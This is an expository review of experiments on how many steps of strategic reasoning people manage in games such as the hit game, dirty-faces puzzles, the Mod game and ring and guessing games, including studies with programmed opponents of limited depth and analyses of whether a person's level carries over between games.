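*Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Grehl and Tutić, 2015) tested 269 people in Leipzig, nearly all students, on the dirty-faces puzzle and a race called the hit game. In the race, two players take turns picking a number from a small range, and each pick is added to a running total. The first player to bring the total to or past the target wins.

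Suppose the target is 11 and players can pick 1, 2 or 3. A player who leaves her opponent with 4 to go will win, because he must leave her with 1, 2 or 3. If she leaves him with 8 to go, she can bring the remainder down to 4 on her next turn, whatever he picks. She should therefore start with 3, which leaves 8. Winning this way takes three correct picks, including the first, which Grehl and Tutić count as three steps of reasoning.

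Race games have an advantage over most of the games in earlier sections. A player who starts in a winning position can force a win whatever the other player does, so her expectations of him don't matter. Only one player can win, which leaves little room for generosity. A race between two people can therefore measure capacity without a computer opponent, although Bayer and Renou point out that this requires everyone to take for granted that nobody will deliberately give up a win.

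Level-k scoring is useless here, however, because even a level-1 player, who expects the opponent to pick at random, does best by playing the winning strategy to the end. All levels above zero should therefore play equally well.

Grehl and Tutić used a computer opponent partly so that every student could start from a winning position. A human opponent might also make a mistake that let a student win despite an earlier error. The computer never made such mistakes, and the students knew that it played rationally. When it was in a losing position, it always picked the smallest number allowed, to reduce the student's chance of winning by luck.

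The students played seven races, each requiring two to five correct picks, and won 2.58 on average. To discount lucky wins, Grehl and Tutić gave a student an index of i only if she had won every race that needed up to i correct picks. Seven percent of students had an index of one, 87% had two, 6% had three and none reached four.

Even the 6% may have won by luck. Three races required exactly three correct picks. A student who can plan two picks but has to guess the one before them has a one in three chance of winning one of these races and a one in two chance of winning each of the other two, so she would win all three about 8% of the time. Over all seven races she should win about 2.7, slightly more than the students did.

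Their thinking times suggest that some could do a little better than that. Students who spent longer on a pick three from the end were more likely to win. Thinking longer about earlier picks made no difference, probably because those were too hard for almost everyone.

The index may also be too strict. To stop students from copying their earlier answers, Grehl and Tutić set two races in a row with a target of 11 but raised the smallest allowed pick from 1 to 2 in the second, which changed the correct first pick from 3 to 2. Students who had won the first of these races were much more likely to lose the second, presumably because many of them picked 3 again. A student who could plan three picks but was careless once would have an index of two.

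There is fairly good evidence that most students could manage two steps, although only one paid race required exactly two correct picks. In that race, 93% of students won, whereas a blind guess at the first pick would have won half the time. Students also rarely made mistakes two picks from the end of the longer races.

### The same puzzle with computers and with people

The Leipzig students then played the dirty-faces game in groups of four to six, both with computers and with each other. Grehl and Tutić told each student that the computers reasoned correctly and that they assumed the student would too. This closes the gap in the Adelaide instructions.

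The students solved 36.6% of the puzzles with computers and 41.9% of those with people. After allowing for difficulty, order and other differences, Grehl and Tutić found no effect of the type of opponent, and they concluded that beliefs about the other players' rationality were "completely irrelevant" in this game. The success rates were:

| Steps needed | Marked, with computers | Marked, with people | Unmarked, with computers | Unmarked, with people |
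|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% | – | – |
| 2 | 44% | 65% | 57% | 83% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% | 32% | 46% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 20% | no usable games |

Marked players did worse than unmarked ones who needed the same number of steps. Grehl and Tutić think a player is more likely to start wondering when the others suddenly announce that they are marked than when they keep answering that they don't know. Bayer and Renou saw no such difference among the people who got only one puzzle, but each situation had only about 18 such people.

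The Leipzig students also did no better when they thought longer before the crucial turn, when they first had enough information to work out the answer. They seem to have reacted to what the others had just announced rather than planning the whole chain in advance.

The result for one step has little to do with reasoning. A student who sees no marks knows that she is marked, yet 22% of those who played with people didn't announce it immediately. Grehl and Tutić suspect that these students wanted to trick the others into thinking that they were marked too, a motive they wouldn't have had with computers. If so, 71 of the 92 other players in these games fell for it. All but one of the 24 students who waited announced their own mark on the next turn. By waiting, each gave up a 5% chance of winning half a euro.

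Students who won more races also solved more dirty-faces puzzles. Each extra win was associated with about 24% higher odds of solving a puzzle, after controlling for Cognitive Reflection Test scores and other factors. Grehl and Tutić suggest that there may be a general ability to reason in steps. Much of the variation in wins was probably due to luck, so the real link may be stronger than this estimate.

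### Why the two experiments may disagree

The difference between 36.6% and 41.9% exaggerates how well the Leipzig students did with people. Games with people included a larger share of two-step puzzles. With the same mix of puzzles as in the computer games, the students would have solved about 39%. Most of them had also practiced, because 193 of the 269 played with the computers first.

The fairest comparison is between students who had not yet played either version. Marked players who needed two steps of reasoning solved 40% of the puzzles whether they started with computers or with people. Those who needed three steps solved 11% if they started with computers and 9% if they started with people. Unmarked players who needed two steps did much better if they started with people. This comparison still doesn't suggest that flawless computers generally helped.

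The prizes were also small. A Leipzig student who announced her type correctly got a lottery ticket that could win her half a euro. The chance of winning started at 100% and fell by five percentage points each time she answered that she didn't know. A student who never announced a type got a ticket with a 60% chance, so solving a four-step puzzle was worth about 12 cents more than not trying. In Adelaide, each mistake cost 2.50 Australian dollars, about a quarter of the hourly wage in a student job at the time. The larger stakes may explain why success was higher there. If few Leipzig students tried to solve the harder puzzles, playing with computers instead of people would have made little difference to their results.

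The lottery tickets also meant that moderate doubts about other players shouldn't have changed what a student did. Suppose a marked player sees one other mark and correctly believes that someone in the other player's position fails to speak up 22% of the time. By the formula above, she is 82% likely to be marked. Announcing this on the second turn gives her a 0.95 × 0.82, or 78%, chance of winning, compared with 60% for staying silent. She should stay silent only if she thinks the other player fails to speak up more than 58% of the time. Beliefs may therefore have been irrelevant in Leipzig because of the payoffs, not because people never doubt each other.

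Grehl and Tutić also had to exclude most of the games in which a marked player had visibly made a mistake, because there was often no logically correct way to continue. This removed about a fifth of the observations from the games with people, nearly all of them at three steps or more. These were the games in which students had the most reason to doubt the other players. In the remaining games, the marked players had mostly behaved as flawless computers would, so the exclusion made the two conditions more alike.

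Grehl and Tutić suggest that the puzzle may be so complex that inexperienced people don't think about the other players' rationality at all. They recommend similar experiments with simpler games or more experienced subjects.

Bayer and Renou (2026) have since compared human and computer partners in one study, *Interacting with Man or Machine*. An earlier version, *Facing Man or Machine*, offered prizes of 75 Australian dollars per person, and according to Grehl and Tutić, nobody in that experiment failed the one-step puzzle. In the published study, people did much better with other humans on simple puzzles and much better with computers on difficult ones, so an average over all the puzzles could hide both effects. The Leipzig results fit only the first half of this pattern, since students did better with people at two steps but marked players did no better with computers at three or four.

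In additional experiments, subjects played with human experts. Bayer and Renou conclude from these that the differences arise because people know that the computer reasons correctly, not because it isn't human.

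## Computer opponents that reason to a limited depth

A subject playing against the flawless computers in Taiwan, Adelaide and Leipzig could never reason too far. An experimenter can instead program the computer to reason to a chosen finite depth. The subject then does best by reasoning exactly one step further than the program, and going too far can lower her payoff as much as stopping too early.

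A person who can reason two steps deep may see no point in doing so against a computer that plays perfectly, but two steps are enough against a program that reasons only one step deep. The experimenter can then increase the program's depth until the person stops keeping up.

### Short-sighted and predictive opponents

Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang published an early experiment of this kind in 2002. Their subjects played short games in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or move on. As in the follow-up by Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), in *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*, there were at most three decisions. Suppose the subject makes the first and third, a programmed opponent makes the second, and the payoffs are these:

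| Where the game ends | Subject earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| A: the subject stops immediately | 3 | 4 |
| B: the opponent stops | 2 | 2 |
| C: the subject stops at her second turn | 1 | 3 |
| D: nobody stops | 4 | 1 |

A short-sighted opponent compares only its payoffs at B and C. It moves on, since 3 is more than 2, and the subject then goes to D and earns 4, so she should move on at the start. A predictive opponent predicts that she would go to D and leave it with 1, so it stops at B, where she earns 2. Against this opponent, she should stop at the start and take 3.

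Psychologists describe these opponents in terms of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. The short-sighted program does not model the subject's mental states, so it is zero-order, and she needs first-order reasoning to predict it. The predictive program is first-order, so she needs second-order reasoning to predict it. If she uses second-order reasoning against the short-sighted program, she stops immediately and earns 3 instead of a possible 4.

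Hedden and Zhang found that people began by assuming the opponent was short-sighted, and that those who faced the predictive program were slow to drop this assumption. The starting assumption doesn't show much about how deeply they could reason, because it's reasonable to assume something simple about an unfamiliar opponent. The slow adjustment is also ambiguous, because some people may have struggled with the extra step of reasoning, while others may have needed many games to notice that the opponent was looking ahead.

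The type of game probably also mattered. In *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, Qu, Doshi and Goodie point to evidence that people reason more deeply in competitive games, which are simpler to represent. If one player's gain is the other's loss, for example, a subject has to track only one number for each outcome.

### How a theory-of-mind agent picks a number

Seth Frey and Robert Goldstone introduced the Mod game, a competitive game. In the two-player version, both players choose a number from 1 to 24, and a player scores a point by choosing exactly one more than the other. The numbers form a circle, so 1 beats 24. With three numbers instead of 24, the game would be much like rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, players choose at random, but people are bad at choosing randomly, and an opponent who spots a pattern in their choices can exploit it.

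In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij built programs, called agents, that look for such patterns at different orders of theory of mind.

The zero-order agent keeps a list of 24 probabilities, one for each number the other player might choose. After each round, it multiplies every probability by 1 − λ, where λ is a learning speed between 0 and 1, and then adds λ to the probability of the number the other player just chose. Suppose λ is 0.5 and all the probabilities start at 1/24. If the other player chooses 4, the probability of 4 rises to 0.52. If she then chooses 9, the probability of 9 rises to 0.51 and that of 4 falls to 0.26. At this learning speed, the probability of her latest choice is always at least 0.5, so the agent always plays one more than her last number.

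The first-order agent works out what it would do in the human player's place. It would look at the agent's past choices, expect the last one to be repeated, and play one more than that. The agent therefore plays two more than its own last choice. A second-order agent models the player as a first-order agent, a third-order agent models the player as a second-order agent, and so on.

If the agent last chose 10 and the subject last chose 4, the highest-order prediction of each agent leads to these choices:

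| Order of the agent | What it predicts about the subject | What it plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She repeats 4 | 5 |
| 1 | She expects 10 and plays 11 | 12 |
| 2 | She expects 5 and plays 6 | 7 |
| 3 | She expects 12 and plays 13 | 14 |

An agent doesn't always use its highest order, however. A third-order agent makes all four predictions and keeps track of how well they do. Its confidence in a prediction, c, changes after each round:

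- If the prediction was right, c becomes (1 − λ) × c + λ.
- If the prediction was wrong, c becomes (1 − λ) × c.

With λ at 0.5, a confidence of 0.8 rises to 0.9 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.4 after a wrong one. Three wrong predictions in a row lower it from 0.8 to 0.1, and the agent may then act on a lower order. The label "third-order" therefore refers to the highest order the agent can use. A subject who wants to stay one order above the agent may have to reason at a lower order when the agent does.

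De Weerd and Verbrugge's group first compared simulations with data from people who had played the Mod game in groups for 100 rounds. People tended to choose a number 0 to 4 higher than their previous one, and to keep their jumps about the same size from round to round. Groups of zero-order agents almost always moved up by one, and first-order agents kept changing the size of their jumps. Second-order and third-order agents behaved more like people, although they were less variable. This suggests that people may have been reasoning at higher orders, but other processes could produce the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't show which order any particular person used.

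### Estimating a person's order

To estimate how people reason, the researchers fit the agents to their choices. For each order, they calculate how likely an agent of that order would have been to make the choices that the person actually made. People make mistakes, so the fitted agent doesn't always choose the best number. Instead, the probability that it chooses number i is proportional to

exp(EV(i) / β),

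where EV(i) is the score it expects from i and β measures how noisy its choices are. Every order has the same two adjustable quantities, β and λ, so the deeper agents don't fit better just because they have more of them.

The researchers also include strategies that need no theory of mind. A player may add a fixed amount to her own last number, add a fixed amount to the opponent's last number, or keep her number after a win and change it after a loss. The researchers then use random-effects Bayesian model selection to estimate what share of the population follows each strategy.

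An earlier experiment in Groningen used this method on matching pennies, a game with only two choices. Many of the children and adults seemed to use theory of mind, but the method also often classified people as just reacting to the previous round. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge suggest in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* that the 1.3 seconds allowed for each choice may have been too short, or that two choices reveal too little about a player's strategy.

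The second explanation matters for the estimates as well as for the players. A strategy that correctly predicts a choice with certainty gives that choice twice the probability that random guessing would in matching pennies, and 24 times the probability in the Mod game. Three correct predictions in the Mod game are therefore about as informative as fourteen in matching pennies.

### Do people reach the fourth order?

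Veltman and colleagues had 16 students play the two-player Mod game against first-order, second-order and third-order agents. The students read about the orders beforehand, and the screen showed which order they were facing. A fourth opponent switched at random between the three orders every round, and the students didn't know its order. Each student played every opponent twice, for 20 rounds each time.

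| Opponent | Students' median wins out of 20 | Opponent's median wins | Students' average time per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 0 | 3.7 seconds |
| Second-order | 5 | 3 | 5.7 seconds |
| Third-order | 3 | 2 | 6.7 seconds |
| Random order | 1 | 1 | 4.8 seconds |

Somebody guessing at random would win slightly less than one round in 20. The students won significantly more often than that against every opponent except the one with a random order, and they took longer to choose against the deeper opponents.

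When students faced the first-order agent, an estimated 26% used second-order reasoning and 22% used first-order. First-order reasoning can be enough against this agent, because if it keeps losing, it stops using its first-order prediction and plays like a zero-order agent. When students faced the third-order agent, the most common strategies were third-order (23%) and fourth-order (21%). Veltman and colleagues call this fourth-order reasoning unprecedented, and also report that students with higher estimated orders tended to win more.

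The word "unprecedented" overstates the evidence for fourth-order reasoning. Twenty-one percent of 16 students is three or four people, and an even spread over the eight strategies compared would have put 12.5% in each. The link with winning is also partly automatic, because the method labels students fourth-order if they pick the numbers a fourth-order agent would pick, and those numbers tend to beat a third-order agent.

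The students may also have found simpler ways to win. Suppose the first-order agent has just played 23 and lost to 24. It expects the student to play 24 again, so it plays 1, and she wins by playing 2. (A zero-order agent would also play 1, which is why Veltman and colleagues left that agent out.) As long as she keeps winning, she only has to add two to her own last number, and this was the most common step for all 16 students against the first-order agent.

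Veltman and colleagues reply that a strategy of always adding two fits the data poorly. Their version of the strategy spreads mistakes evenly over the other 23 numbers, but when students didn't add two, they usually chose a number slightly above their own last number or the opponent's. However, a student who was adding two and sometimes miscounted would also end up close to her last number, and the comparison didn't include a strategy with that kind of mistake.

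The screen showed the numbers in a circle, which may have led students to think about how far the opponent moved rather than which number it chose. Veltman and colleagues point out that a zero-order agent that tracks moves behaves much like a first-order agent that tracks numbers. The estimated order therefore depends on what the researchers assume a zero-order player pays attention to.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates don't depend entirely on one design. The method correctly identified the orders of the three fixed agents from their choices in this experiment, and in earlier work it identified the orders of agents that a different group had built. So it can tell programs apart, but people may be doing something that none of the programs does.

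### Opponents whose depth the subject has to discover

*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 553 people, who played rock-paper-scissors and similar games. In some of the studies, people played against programs that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. Nobody told them when the level changed, and they couldn't distinguish the programs from human opponents.

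About 80% of people adapted to programs at all three levels, although they scored less against the deeper ones. The researchers estimated a maximum level of 3 for 79% of people. No program went above level 2, so people had no reason to go beyond level 3, though some may have been able to.

Levels in this study are numbered one higher than the equivalent orders in the Groningen work. A level-0 player here tends to repeat its own recent choices, and a level-1 player responds to those choices. The zero-order agent in the Groningen work already responds to the other player's past choices, so it corresponds to level 1. Level 3 is therefore second-order reasoning, and the fourth-order students in the Mod game would be at level 5.

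Buergi and colleagues also tested what people expect a level-0 player to do. They compared models in which people track how often each action occurs, which rewards it earns, or both. The model based only on how often actions occur fitted best, whether the opponents were human or artificial. The starting point of their scale is therefore less arbitrary than if they had assumed it.

With only three choices, though, a level-3 player makes the same choice as someone who copies the opponent's favourite. If the opponent has been favouring paper, a level-1 player picks scissors, a level-2 opponent anticipates this and picks rock, and a level-3 player beats rock with paper. A player who had only noticed that copying worked would therefore look like a level-3 reasoner.

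Buergi and colleagues' model of adaptive reasoning outperformed several models of simpler learning, including reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever has been rewarded. This makes it unlikely that most people were just learning which of the three actions earned the most. But it may not rule out that people tried a few simple rules, such as copying the opponent, and kept the one that worked.

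### The same agent as a player or a slot machine

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, varied what people thought they were doing while keeping the opponents the same. Their agents also nest one player's view inside another's, but their learning is more elaborate. A first-order agent estimates from the other player's choices how quickly her expectations change and how noisy her choices are, whereas the Groningen agents assume that she learns at the same speed as they do. Agents of higher orders also estimate the other player's order.

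The researchers analysed data from 26 people, who each chose repeatedly between two options. In half of the sessions, the instructions described a game of hide-and-seek against other players, with the subject as the seeker. In the other half, they described a choice between two slot machines, only one of which would win each time. The laboratory didn't allow false instructions, so nobody explicitly told subjects that they were playing each other. But the subjects sat in groups in the same room, and the instructions mentioned "four different players".

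In both versions, subjects faced one random sequence with a 65% bias towards one option, as well as learning agents of different orders, and were told only whether they had chosen correctly. People beat the more sophisticated agents in the hide-and-seek version but lost to them in the slot-machine version. Models with theory of mind best explained people's choices only in the hide-and-seek version.

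People in the slot-machine version could reason about an opponent who was reasoning about them, but they had no reason to think there was an opponent. An experimenter who had run only that version might have concluded that they lacked the ability. A low estimated order is therefore weak evidence of low capacity unless subjects know what they are facing. Knowingly playing a computer is a different situation, since people in the slot-machine version didn't think they were playing anybody.

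The study also shows how hard it is to distinguish theory of mind from simple reactions. Devaine and colleagues simulated their agents against a random opponent and tried to predict the agents' choices with a weighted sum of both players' past choices. This predicted between 72% and 86% of choices, depending on the agent, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even an agent that uses nested beliefs therefore makes most of its choices as if it were following a much simpler rule. With only two options, it can take many rounds to tell the difference.

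### Learning, memory and depth

In all these repeated games, subjects have to learn how the opponent behaves and work out how to respond. A person who can reason at a high order but takes 15 rounds to recognise the opponent's strategy will score badly in a block of 20. In Groningen, the screen showed only the previous round's choices, so students had to remember any earlier rounds they wanted to use. Buergi and colleagues displayed the history in some of their studies and not in others, and their model fitted best either way. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain their main result, but it could still affect how well individuals do.

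Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, found a more direct reason to separate learning from depth of reasoning. In their game, each player has two choices, and both players would earn the same on average in equilibrium. One player's largest payoff comes from the choice she should make more often, while the other's comes from the choice she should make less often, so the second player has to resist an attractive option.

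In one experiment, 76 people in Trento played 100 rounds against each of two programs. They knew they were playing against an algorithm that adapted to their choices. The simpler program responded to how often the person had made each choice, much as a zero-order agent does. The other also took into account how its own choices would influence the person's next choice.

People in the favourable role won more against the simpler program, while those in the unfavourable role did about equally well against both. Griessinger and colleagues also classified each person's learning against each program as more or less sophisticated. The classification was the same against both programs for 84% of people in the unfavourable role, compared with 57% in the favourable role. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so whether someone's depth looked fixed or flexible could depend on which role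 she was given.

Another 64 people, in Lyon, played the repeated game against each other and also played some games once, without feedback. Sophisticated learning in the repeated game didn't correspond directly to strategic reasoning in the one-off games. An order estimated from 100 rounds of play may therefore measure something different from scores in ring games and guessing games, where subjects see no results until the end.

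An experimenter can keep the computer from learning across games by having it start each one afresh. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 50 students played 48 short games with a computer, taking turns to end the game or move on. The students knew that the computer ignored what they had done in earlier games. They also knew that it assumed they had some plan and played its best response to it, but not which plan it assumed.

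In one game, the computer moved first and gave up a payoff larger than the 3 it could get by stopping at its next turn. A student could infer from this that the computer was playing for the 6 available at the end and would move on again. Stopping would earn her 2, while moving on would earn her 4 if she was right and 1 if she was wrong. In a second game, the computer had given up less than 3, so its first move was weaker evidence of what it would do next.

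As this reasoning predicts, students stopped significantly more often in the second game. But only 14 of the 50 clearly did so, 5 clearly did the opposite, and the other 31 played the two games about the same way. When students explained their strategies afterwards, they most often mentioned their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer. A cautious student could have followed the whole argument and still stopped to secure her 2 marbles because she doubted that the computer would move on.

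## Whether a person's level carries over from one game to another

If depth of reasoning is a personal trait, someone's level in one game should help predict how she plays another. Experimenters have mostly failed to find this across different kinds of games when people play each other. Levels carry over better in the Taiwanese experiment with computer opponents, but mainly for students who solve the games completely.

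### Three meanings of a stable level

Someone who says that levels carry over could mean several things. Georganas and colleagues write three of them as separate restrictions on the realized level, k:

- A person has the same level in every game. For any two games γ and γ′, and the same information τ about the opponent, k(γ, τ) = k(γ′, τ).
- People keep the same ranking. If Ann's level is at least as high as Bob's in one game, it is at least as high in every other game.
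- Games keep the same ranking. If Ann's level in ring games is at least as high as her level in guessing games, the same is true of everybody else.

Suppose Ann scores at level three in ring games and level two in guessing games, while Bob scores at level two in ring games and level one in guessing games. Both change level between games, but Ann scores higher than Bob in each game, and both score higher in ring games. If Bob had instead scored at level one in ring games and level three in guessing games, he would be ahead of Ann in guessing games, and only Ann would have scored higher in ring games.

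An experimenter who wants to predict people's exact choices in a new game needs each person's level to stay the same from game to game. If she only wants to use a game as a test of ability, people's levels can change as long as their ranking relative to one another doesn't. If games had the same order of difficulty for different people, she could say that one game is harder than another for people in general.

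### When the other players are people

Early evidence suggested that a person's level often carries over between similar games. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1995) estimated how each of 48 people reasoned in nine games, then looked at the same people's choices in three more games of the same kind. They counted 35 of the 48 (73%) as stable.

However, Georganas and colleagues explain that Stahl and Wilson, who considered six types, counted a person as stable if her later choices left at least a 15% chance that she was the same type as before. If all six types were equally likely at the start, someone whose later choices fitted every type equally well would have a 17% chance of being each one, and would count as stable.

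There is stronger evidence that a person's level is stable within one kind of game. Colin Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that in a set of 22 games, people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6.

Georganas and colleagues tested stability more strictly, with 116 students at Ohio State University playing two families of games. Six were guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which a player aims for a multiple of the other player's guess. The other four were new games that Georganas and colleagues call undercutting games.

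In the simplest undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less than the other's number if that number is 4 or less, or by picking 4 if it is higher. A level-1 player expects the other to pick at random, so picks 4. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1, the equilibrium choice.

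The table shows the chance that a student had the same level in two games, and what that chance would be if the levels were independent. The last column covers pairs of students whose levels differed from each other in both games. It shows how often the same student had the higher level both times. If levels were random, this would happen half the time.

| Games compared | Same level | Same level by chance | Pairs that kept their order |
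|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 77% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 53% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 48% |

Levels were fairly stable among the undercutting games, where 39% of students had the same level all four times. They were close to random among the guessing games, where only 6% had the same level all six times. A student's level in one family of games did not help predict her level in the other.

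The students didn't agree about which family was harder, either. One of the undercutting games seemed easier than the rest, because 44% of students played its equilibrium, compared with 28% or 29% in the others.

### Why levels may change between games

Some of the instability could be measurement error. Only 14% of guesses in the Ohio guessing games exactly matched the prediction of any level above zero. Georganas and colleagues had to assign the rest to levels by how close each guess came to the predictions, which makes a level based on a single guess unreliable. But using several guesses for each estimate didn't make the students' ranking more stable.

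Estimating each person's level from more games did help in the data from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment. When Georganas and colleagues used one game for each estimate, 64% of pairs of subjects kept their order. When they used eight, the figure rose to almost 78% at best. Those subjects had read much longer instructions and passed a test on finding best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted more of them to reason in levels.

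On one view, level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, which some games bring out and others don't. The best evidence offered for it is a guessing game whose payoffs were changed so that each player had a dominant strategy. Very few students chose that strategy, and guesses as a whole hardly changed. If the students had been working out best responses, their guesses should have changed a lot.

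Expectations about the other players could also make levels unstable. In the undercutting games, students reasoned more deeply against the person in the room who had scored best on a set of quizzes than against the person who had scored worst, so at least some of them were adjusting to their opponent. A student who expected opponents to behave differently in undercutting games and guessing games could likewise have changed level between them.

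Against people, playing at a higher level doesn't necessarily mean playing better. Georganas and colleagues classified half of the students in their guessing games as level 1, so level-2 players had the highest expected earnings. Level-2 players also did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test than students classified as level 3 or equilibrium players. The other quizzes, which included an IQ test and a memory test, mostly didn't predict levels. These results are what one would expect if a person's level partly reflects a forecast of other people's choices.

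Levels in ring games haven't carried over much better. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues compared ring games with beauty contests and other games in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (2019). According to Chen and colleagues, the correlation between people's levels in ring games and beauty contests was only 0.10, so levels in one game explained about 1% of the variation in levels in the other. Cerigioni and colleagues report significantly fewer errors in their e-ring games.

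Chen and colleagues think these weak correlations arise because people hold different beliefs about their opponents' rationality. If they are right, telling people that they are playing against a computer should make their levels more stable across games.

In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) had people play five classes of games and found that their depth of reasoning changed both within and between classes. They argue that these changes can't easily be explained by changing beliefs about other people's depth, or by confusion, random choice or low cognitive ability. An earlier version of the paper reported that most people were inconsistent even in "extremely closely related games". If beliefs aren't the main cause, using computer opponents to control them will remove only part of the inconsistency.

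### The Taiwanese students in both families of games

The Taiwanese experiment is a good test because each of the 293 students played both families of games against both kinds of opponent. According to Chen and colleagues, 112 of them (38%) had the same score in both families against the computers.

Slightly more students, 121 (41%), had the same score in both families against the recorded choices. But these figures mean little unless we know how often scores would match by chance. If nearly everyone scored one in both families, we would learn nothing about individuals from the matches.

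Chen and colleagues used simulation to estimate how many matches would occur by chance. They created 10,000 samples of 293 imaginary students, gave each student two levels drawn independently from the observed distribution, and counted how often the two levels matched. For the computer condition, the average was 32.8%, about 5.5 percentage points below the real figure. Differences at least this large occurred in 5.8% of the simulated samples (p = 0.058). For the recorded choices, the average was 40.3%, one point below the real figure (p = 0.768).

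Chen and colleagues reject the idea that levels are independent across games when students face computers, although the p-value of 0.058 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They do not reject it when students face recorded choices. They conclude that fixing students' beliefs made their levels more stable.

The comparison also depends on the distribution used in the simulation. The simulated averages come from drawing both levels from the students' overall scores. An overall score is the lower of a student's two scores, so this distribution puts more students at level one and makes accidental matches more common. Against the recorded choices, for example, 173 students had an overall score of one, but only 147 scored one in the ring games and 140 in the guessing games.

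It makes more sense to draw the ring level from the ring scores and the guessing level from the guessing scores. The published counts then give much lower figures for chance:

| Opponent | Students with the same level | Chance, using overall scores | Chance, using separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 38.2% | 32.8% | 26.5% |
| Recorded choices | 41.3% | 40.3% | 31.9% |

With the separate scores, the sharp contrast between the two conditions mostly disappears. Students kept the same level more often than chance would predict in both conditions, by about 12 percentage points against the computers and 9 against the recorded choices. The standard error on such figures is roughly three points, so neither excess looks like chance.

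The correlations are similar too. Chen and colleagues' counts imply a correlation between ring scores and guessing scores of about 0.52 against the computers and 0.43 against the recorded choices. Both are far above the 0.10 in Cerigioni and colleagues' experiment, so something other than the computers must have helped raise them. The recorded players had also faced computers, and many of the students had read about the computers before they played against the recorded choices.

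### Who is ahead, and which game is harder

The ranking of people is better evidence, because if levels in the two game families were independent, half of the pairs of people would keep their order by chance, whatever the distributions of levels. Among pairs whose scores differed in both families, 77% kept their order against the computers and 73% against the recorded choices.

The stability of students' rankings depended on which opponents they faced first. Among students who faced the computers first, 76% of pairs kept their order in the computer games, compared with 66% in the recorded-choice games among students who faced the recorded choices first. Chen and colleagues find this difference significant (p = 0.026), and it is the best evidence that computer opponents make rankings more stable. Among students who had already played the computers, 78% of pairs also kept their order against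 the recorded choices.

So belief control probably helped, by about ten percentage points. It can't be the whole reason the Taiwanese students were more consistent than those in Ohio, where only 48% of pairs kept their order across families of games. The two experiments also used different games and scoring rules.

The students' levels didn't rank the two families of games nearly as well. Against the computers, 117 students scored higher in the ring games and 64 scored higher in the guessing games. Chen and colleagues find this imbalance larger than chance would produce and suggest that levels can measure how difficult a game is, but more than a third of the students whose scores differed did better in the guessing games.

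It also isn't clear from the scores which family of games is harder. Only two students scored zero in the ring games, compared with 43 in the guessing games, but the guessing games also had more top scores (88 compared with 74). A student can avoid a zero in the ring games by spotting player 4's dominant choice twice, while one dominated number out of three gives her a zero in the guessing games. Ranking the families by score may therefore reflect the scoring rule as much as the difficulty of the reasoning.

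### The stability is mostly at the top

A correlation of 0.52 could mean that each extra step in the ring games goes with an extra step in the guessing games. It could also mean that some people solve both games and the rest are much alike. The counts from the computer condition fit the second description better:

| Score in ring games | Students | Same score in guessing games | Share of all students with that guessing score | Average guessing score |
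|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 45% | 38% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 73 | 7% | 11% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 0% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 74 | 70% | 30% | 3.3 |

Students who scored four in the ring games were more than twice as likely as the average student to score four in the guessing games. Students who scored one in the ring games usually scored one again if they received a definite score, but they did so only slightly more often than other students did. Students who scored two repeated their score less often than chance would predict, and more than half of them dropped to one.

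One hundred and twelve students had the same level in both families of games, compared with about 78 expected if the two scores were independent. About 30 of the 34 extra matches came from students with the top score in both families.

No student scored three in both the ring games and the guessing games, but chance alone would have produced only one or two such students, because only 25 scored three in the ring games and 18 in the guessing games.

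Chen and colleagues described people's levels against computer opponents as "remarkably stable" in their 2024 preprint. In the published article, they call the levels only "relatively stable" and add that people with intermediate levels were inconsistent.

### Three types instead of five levels

The published article tests two explanations for why the middle levels are unstable across games. One is that revealed rationality inflates scores by different amounts in different games. The other is that students in the middle had only learned to avoid bad choices and weren't working through two or three steps.

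To compare these explanations, Chen and colleagues set up a simpler model with three types. Equilibrium types always make the equilibrium choice. A second type never makes a dominated choice but doesn't always find the equilibrium. This type covers everyone who scored one, two or three in the ring games. Random types can make any choice, and they are the only type that makes dominated ones.

Chen and colleagues sorted students by their ring-game choices and used the result to predict their guesses. When the target was two-thirds of the other player's guess, for example, they predicted that equilibrium types would guess 1, types who avoid dominated choices would be equally likely to pick any number from 1 to 67, and random types would pick any number from 1 to 100. They made similar predictions from the revealed rationality scores and from the level-k model. They then added up the squared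 gaps between the predicted and actual percentages of students choosing each number.

The three-type model had 30% to 60% less error than the other two in every guessing game, against both kinds of opponent. The level-k model did only slightly better than revealed rationality, so inflated scores probably explain little of the instability.

This doesn't prove that students in the middle were only avoiding dominated choices. The three-type model makes a vague prediction about them, and vague predictions do well on this test when the more precise ones are wrong. A student who took two steps in the ring games and one or three in the guessing games would fit the three-type model, even though it wouldn't describe how she reasoned. As described, the test also adds up choices across the whole group, so it could favour a model even if the students who solved one family of games were not the ones who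 solved the other.

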